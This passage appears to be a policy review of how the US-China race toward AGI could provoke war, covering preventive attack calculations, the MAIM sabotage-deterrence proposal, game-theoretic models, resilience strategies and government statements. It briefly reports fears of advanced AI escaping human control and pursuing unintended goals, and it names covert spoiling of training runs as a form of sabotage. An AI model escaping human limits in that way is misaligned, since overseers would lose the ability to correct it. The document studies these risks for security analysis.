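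In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that two things must happen for the AI race to cause a war that would not otherwise occur. The race must give some leader a new motive to use force, and that leader must then decide that force is worth the risk. Most writing on AI and war covers only the motive. Mueller points out that states are often hostile to each other but rarely go to war, and he sees no reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes over AI unless leaders believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous.

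### Larger arsenals and faster launches

The least violent response to fear of coercion is to buy more weapons. Suppose a state keeps 300 nuclear weapons in separate places and thinks its rival could destroy 99 per cent of them, leaving three. If it starts to fear that AI will raise the figure to 99.5 per cent, it needs 600 weapons to be left with three. If AI never gives the rival that ability, the state still has 600 weapons, and the rival has to guess why it bought the extra 300.

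The political scientist Robert Jervis described this problem, the security dilemma, in the 1970s. One state's efforts to protect itself can make another feel less safe, and when neither can tell whether the other is preparing to defend or attack, both assume an attack. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks AI makes the dilemma harder because progress is hidden in datasets, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders can't count as they can missiles. Even James Fearon, who does not expect AI to end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, accepts that it could lead to more nuclear arms racing and dangerous changes in how states control their weapons.

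Fear can also shorten the time a government allows itself before launching. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how this could happen even if AI poses no threat to nuclear forces. If leaders expect AI to make conventional war so fast that they could lose before thinking properly about nuclear weapons, they may adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to fire. People under time pressure also rely more on snap judgements.

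Suppose, for illustration, that a serious false alarm happens once every five years and that each has a 1 per cent chance of ending in a launch. The risk of a launch over a decade is then about 2 per cent. If rushed procedures raise the chance per alarm to 5 per cent, the risk over a decade rises to nearly 10 per cent, even if nobody is planning an attack.

Horowitz also argues that uncertainty about AI may make states more careful. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders want to decide for themselves whether to use nuclear weapons. Developers would have to train an early-warning program on simulations, because there is no large set of data from real nuclear attacks. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's nuclear decisions. If early-warning programs did work, they might recognise a launch sooner and give leaders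 more time to think.

Horowitz reconciles the two possibilities by noting that people often trust a new technology too much at first and may later trust it too little. Misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led to friendly-fire deaths in 2003. Union generals in the American Civil War showed too little trust when they preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to better rifles. Horowitz expects the early period of overconfidence to be the most dangerous.

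He also expects states that are confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI, while vulnerable ones such as North Korea or Pakistan may find automation more tempting. This makes his argument less reassuring, because a rival's growing AI lead would weaken states' confidence in their second-strike capability. The states with the most to fear from coercion would then have the strongest reasons to take risks with AI.

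### When a lagging state attacks first

A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead may prefer to attack while it still can. Suppose the lagging state would lose 40 units by attacking the rival's AI programme, including losses from the expected retaliation, and the attack would have a 50 per cent chance of preventing the lead. If the lead did arrive, the state would lose 100 units.

The state attacks if it expects an attack to avoid a greater loss than it causes. If the state thinks a decisive lead is 30 per cent likely, attacking would avoid an expected loss of 15 (0.3 × 0.5 × 100), so it waits. If it thinks the lead is 90 per cent likely, attacking would avoid an expected loss of 45, so it attacks. The threshold is 80 per cent, where the loss avoided and the loss caused are both 40.

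The true likelihood of a decisive lead does not affect this decision. If that likelihood was really 10 per cent, the alarmed state has accepted a loss of 40 to avoid an expected loss of 5, and may have started a war over a lead that would probably never have existed.

| Situation | Belief that a decisive lead is coming | Chance the attack works | Cost of attacking | Loss avoided on average | Decision |
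|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful state | 30% | 50% | 40 | 15 | Waits |
| Alarmed state | 90% | 50% | 40 | 45 | Attacks |
| Alarmed state, well-protected target | 90% | 35% | 40 | 31.5 | Waits |
| Doubtful state, cheap sabotage | 30% | 20% | 5 | 6 | Sabotages |

The last row illustrates Mueller's warning that when a state would lose almost nothing by attacking, it has little reason not to try, even if the attack is unlikely to succeed. A government that would never bomb a data centre on a 30 per cent suspicion might still corrupt the software inside it.

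Pruet and colleagues describe a similar choice. In their scenario, the state leading in AI can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, while the other state is permanently behind and can attack or wait. If AI improves gradually as developers add resources, the lagging state would lose by attacking and could tolerate the results of waiting. If capabilities jump abruptly and give the leader a decisive advantage, the lagging state has a much stronger reason to attack, because waiting could leave it worse off than war would. They conclude that a state's belief that it has time to respond can itself be stabilising.

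Suppose the alarmed state in the example could wait a year and then know for certain whether the lead was coming. Attacking now is worth 5 units to it (45 − 40). If an attack next year would still have a 50 per cent chance of working, waiting is worth 9, because the state would attack only if it needed to and avoid the 40-unit loss otherwise. But if the chance of success would fall to 40 per cent by then, an attack next year would gain nothing, so attacking now is better. Waiting is better only if next year's attack would have at least about a 46 per cent chance of working.

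Pruet and colleagues place "spiky" AI between the gradual and abrupt cases. A sudden jump in hacking ability could alarm a rival as much as a general breakthrough would, especially if the rival expected similar jumps in submarine detection or missile defence.

China, usually assumed to be the lagging state, might not want to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders could be content to let American firms make the discoveries, then copy them and put them to better use. Wrecking the laboratories would spoil that plan. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. The leading state could have a reason to strike if it had developed AGI and wanted to stop others from catching up.

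### Mutually assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states could use this incentive to deter one another. Under mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Their methods could range from covertly spoiling a training run to destroying a data centre. Each state would therefore hold back from making such a bid. The three propose MAIM as one part of a wider strategy that also includes limiting the spread of advanced chips and staying competitive in AI.

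The case for MAIM rests on the danger that a rival could threaten other states' survival, either by controlling a superintelligence or by losing control of one. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to act before either happens. If that is right, governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and they will be safer if they agree in advance on what would provoke it.

Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that there is no clear line for a rival to cross, one of the objections he and two RAND colleagues first raised in an earlier essay. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so no single training run would obviously justify an attack. A state may start a needless war if it strikes early, or act too late if it waits for proof.

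Hidden projects also make war less attractive. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress could ever be good enough to justify a war. Suppose the rival has five separate projects and the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of finding and stopping each one. The chance of stopping all five is about 33 per cent, so even the alarmed state in the example would expect to avoid a loss of only about 30, which is less than it would lose by attacking. But hidden projects also let a state pursue dominance without much fear of sabotage.

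Mazarr also thinks the threat lacks credibility, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. That is a good argument against a campaign to destroy a whole industry, but a weaker one against sabotage that only has to delay the leading project by the roughly seven months separating American and Chinese developers.

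His most serious objection is that MAIM risks escalation. Cold War deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the normal way to enforce the rules. Each government would watch the other's laboratories "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and an ordinary fault in a training run could look like sabotage.

Threatening to retaliate against sabotage may not prevent it. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy its rival's better one. The leader would then have to threaten something worse, and that threat would be less credible. A saboteur that expects to stay anonymous may not take threats of retaliation seriously.

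The critics are more persuasive about open attacks than about covert ones. States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes before, as with Stuxnet, and AI may make this easier. But occasional secret sabotage deters poorly, because a rival cannot easily avoid punishment if it does not know what it will be punished for or by whom.

### Sabotage as a game

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The simplest is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other.

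Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the race itself as a prisoner's dilemma, a view they challenge. If neither state races, each scores 3. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. If both race, each scores 2. Racing is better against a rival that holds back (4 rather than 3) and against one that races (2 rather than 0), so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

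Root then adds the sudden arrival of wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the competition more intense and less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation by punishing betrayal. A wonder weapon might prevent this, since a victim that has lost for good cannot punish anyone.

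The last version of Root's model gives more reason for hope. It includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI, its spread to others and systems that pursue goals nobody intended, which can create conditions for cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also stress that racing is dangerous even for the winner.

Suppose these dangers lower both states' scores by 1.5 points whenever either one races. Racing alone now scores 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same. If both race, each scores 0.5, but a state that holds back while its rival races scores −1.5. The game is now a stag hunt, like the one between two targets deciding whether to refuse a demand together. Each state should hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the other will.

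That standard is hard for rivals that distrust each other to meet, but they can influence whether they meet it, because a state that races makes its opponent more likely to race. This is the main point of *Against racing to AGI*. A separate RAND model also treats acceleration as a choice, in which a government weighs the benefits of being first against dangers such as losing control of AGI or fighting another great power. The conclusion depends heavily on how large the shared risks are, which none of these models can determine.

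### Whether faster progress would be safer

Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. From 1945 to 1962, similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore argues that faster progress could be safer, as long as other states can follow it.

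She thinks it would be enough for governments to share test results, the scale of training, energy use and other signs of capability, without publishing their models. She also imagines AGI helping governments predict how a rival would react to a blockade or a military exercise, so that fewer crises began with a misreading. States could run separate simulations but agree on common assumptions and formats. She acknowledges that a state that shares information while its rival hides it could be at a disadvantage, and that leaders might trust a faulty forecast.

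Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed itself causes danger. Companies already cut corners to release models sooner. Two years before he wrote, they sometimes tested a model for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage expects governments under the same pressure to hand more decisions to machines, and warns of a "flash war" in which automated systems escalate a clash before anyone understands it.

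Brundage also fears a deliberate first strike. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to attack, even on incomplete information. Cold War governments had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways of talking to each other, but AI could change the balance within weeks or months.

Kreps and Brundage also disagreed about timing. She assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been closer to his forecast. If only a few years remain, governments have little time to build the shared understanding her argument depends on.

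Better information can also make an attack more likely, as the earlier example shows. If the lagging state thinks a decisive lead is 90 per cent likely and good information lowers its estimate to 10 per cent, it no longer has a reason to attack. But good information could also raise its estimate from 30 per cent to 90 per cent, which would give it a reason to attack. Pruet and colleagues make a related point about the leading side, which may take more risks if better information makes it confident of winning. Openness is safest when it shows that neither side is close to a decisive advantage.

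Kreps and Brundage agree more about remedies than about speed. Brundage wants common safety standards, with ways to check that states follow them, and thinks the two powers might even benefit if both had strong protection against theft. Each power would generally prefer the other's nuclear command system to be secure, and he hopes they will come to feel the same way about each other's advanced AI.

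### Riding out the transition

A government can also try to make an attack pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, however the race turns out. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing military AI. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

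Both parts affect the decision to attack. If the United States is ahead, stronger protection lowers the chance that a rival's attack will work. In the earlier example, cutting that chance from 50 to 35 per cent made even an alarmed state wait. If the United States falls behind, good countermeasures reduce what it would lose to a rival's lead. If they cut that loss from 100 units to 60, the United States would expect to avoid losing only 27 units by attacking, even if it were 90 per cent sure that the rival would gain the lead.

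In his own chapter, Mueller lists several kinds of protection, including concealment, stronger defences and spare capacity, some of it in allied countries. These measures do not threaten anyone directly, but they cost money immediately, they can slow research, and private firms may resist them. An attacker can also look for whatever is still exposed.

A state that makes its AI facilities safe from attack gives up one way of reassuring a rival. Mueller cites Hendrycks and his co-authors for the idea that a state could deliberately leave those facilities vulnerable, so that others knew they could stop it if necessary.

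If the leader announces defences that will cut an attack's chance of success from 50 to 35 per cent within a year, the alarmed state has its last good opportunity to attack, because attacking now is still worth 5 to it and waiting is worth nothing. A sensible leader would therefore strengthen its defences early, before a rival became convinced that a decisive lead was coming.

Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", is similar to Rideout's. The United States would promise not to attack China's AI programme, improve its intelligence on AI, keep pace in development and make society more resilient. Promises of restraint are hard to believe, for the same reasons that any coercer's assurances are, but this plan relies on them less than MAIM relies on threats. It also fits Mazarr's expectation that AI will bring a series of separate dangers, such as terrorist attacks, rather than a single moment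 of conquest. If an abrupt breakthrough came, resilience would probably still help, but there might be too little time to build it.

### What governments say and what they have done

American officials have mostly talked about winning. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. Some American politicians disagree. In early December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and demanded a ban on superintelligence, according to Newsweek, though he does not speak for the administration.

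Chinese statements put more emphasis on keeping AI under control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects examples, including a call for countries to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". A November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, describing early signs that the most advanced models were escaping human limits and raising the possibility that runaway progress could endanger humanity's survival.

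Fear of losing control of AI is different from fear that a rival will use it for coercion. Fear of losing control gives both powers a reason to cooperate, as in the last version of Root's model. But it could also give one power a reason to sabotage a rival's project that it considered reckless, even if it trusted the rival's intentions.

There is some evidence that the United States and China are willing to cooperate. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that in late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control of nuclear weapons. It suggests that the two countries might next work together to keep AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons. However, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement.

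Governments' actions are better evidence of fear than their statements, and so far those actions do not suggest that either government expects an imminent attack. In June 2026, American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) still urged Congress to create a streamlined federal framework for data centre security. Two months later, the advocacy group ARI (2026) was still asking the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure. A government that seriously expected preventive attacks on its AI industry would probably have moved faster.

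Mazarr finds little sign of panic on the Chinese side either. According to most of the reports he draws on, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Cai Cuihong, an academic at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, argues that more American pressure on Chinese models would push the contest towards open-source AI. She is not an official, but the response she describes is commercial rather than military.

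China's nuclear build-up is harder to interpret. Fear of American AI might be one reason for it, but the build-up began before the recent jump in AI capabilities, and China had other reasons to want a larger force. Horowitz thinks it is too early to measure how AI is affecting nuclear stability. Some of the most important evidence would also be secret, since a state preparing to sabotage a rival's laboratories would want to hide its preparations.
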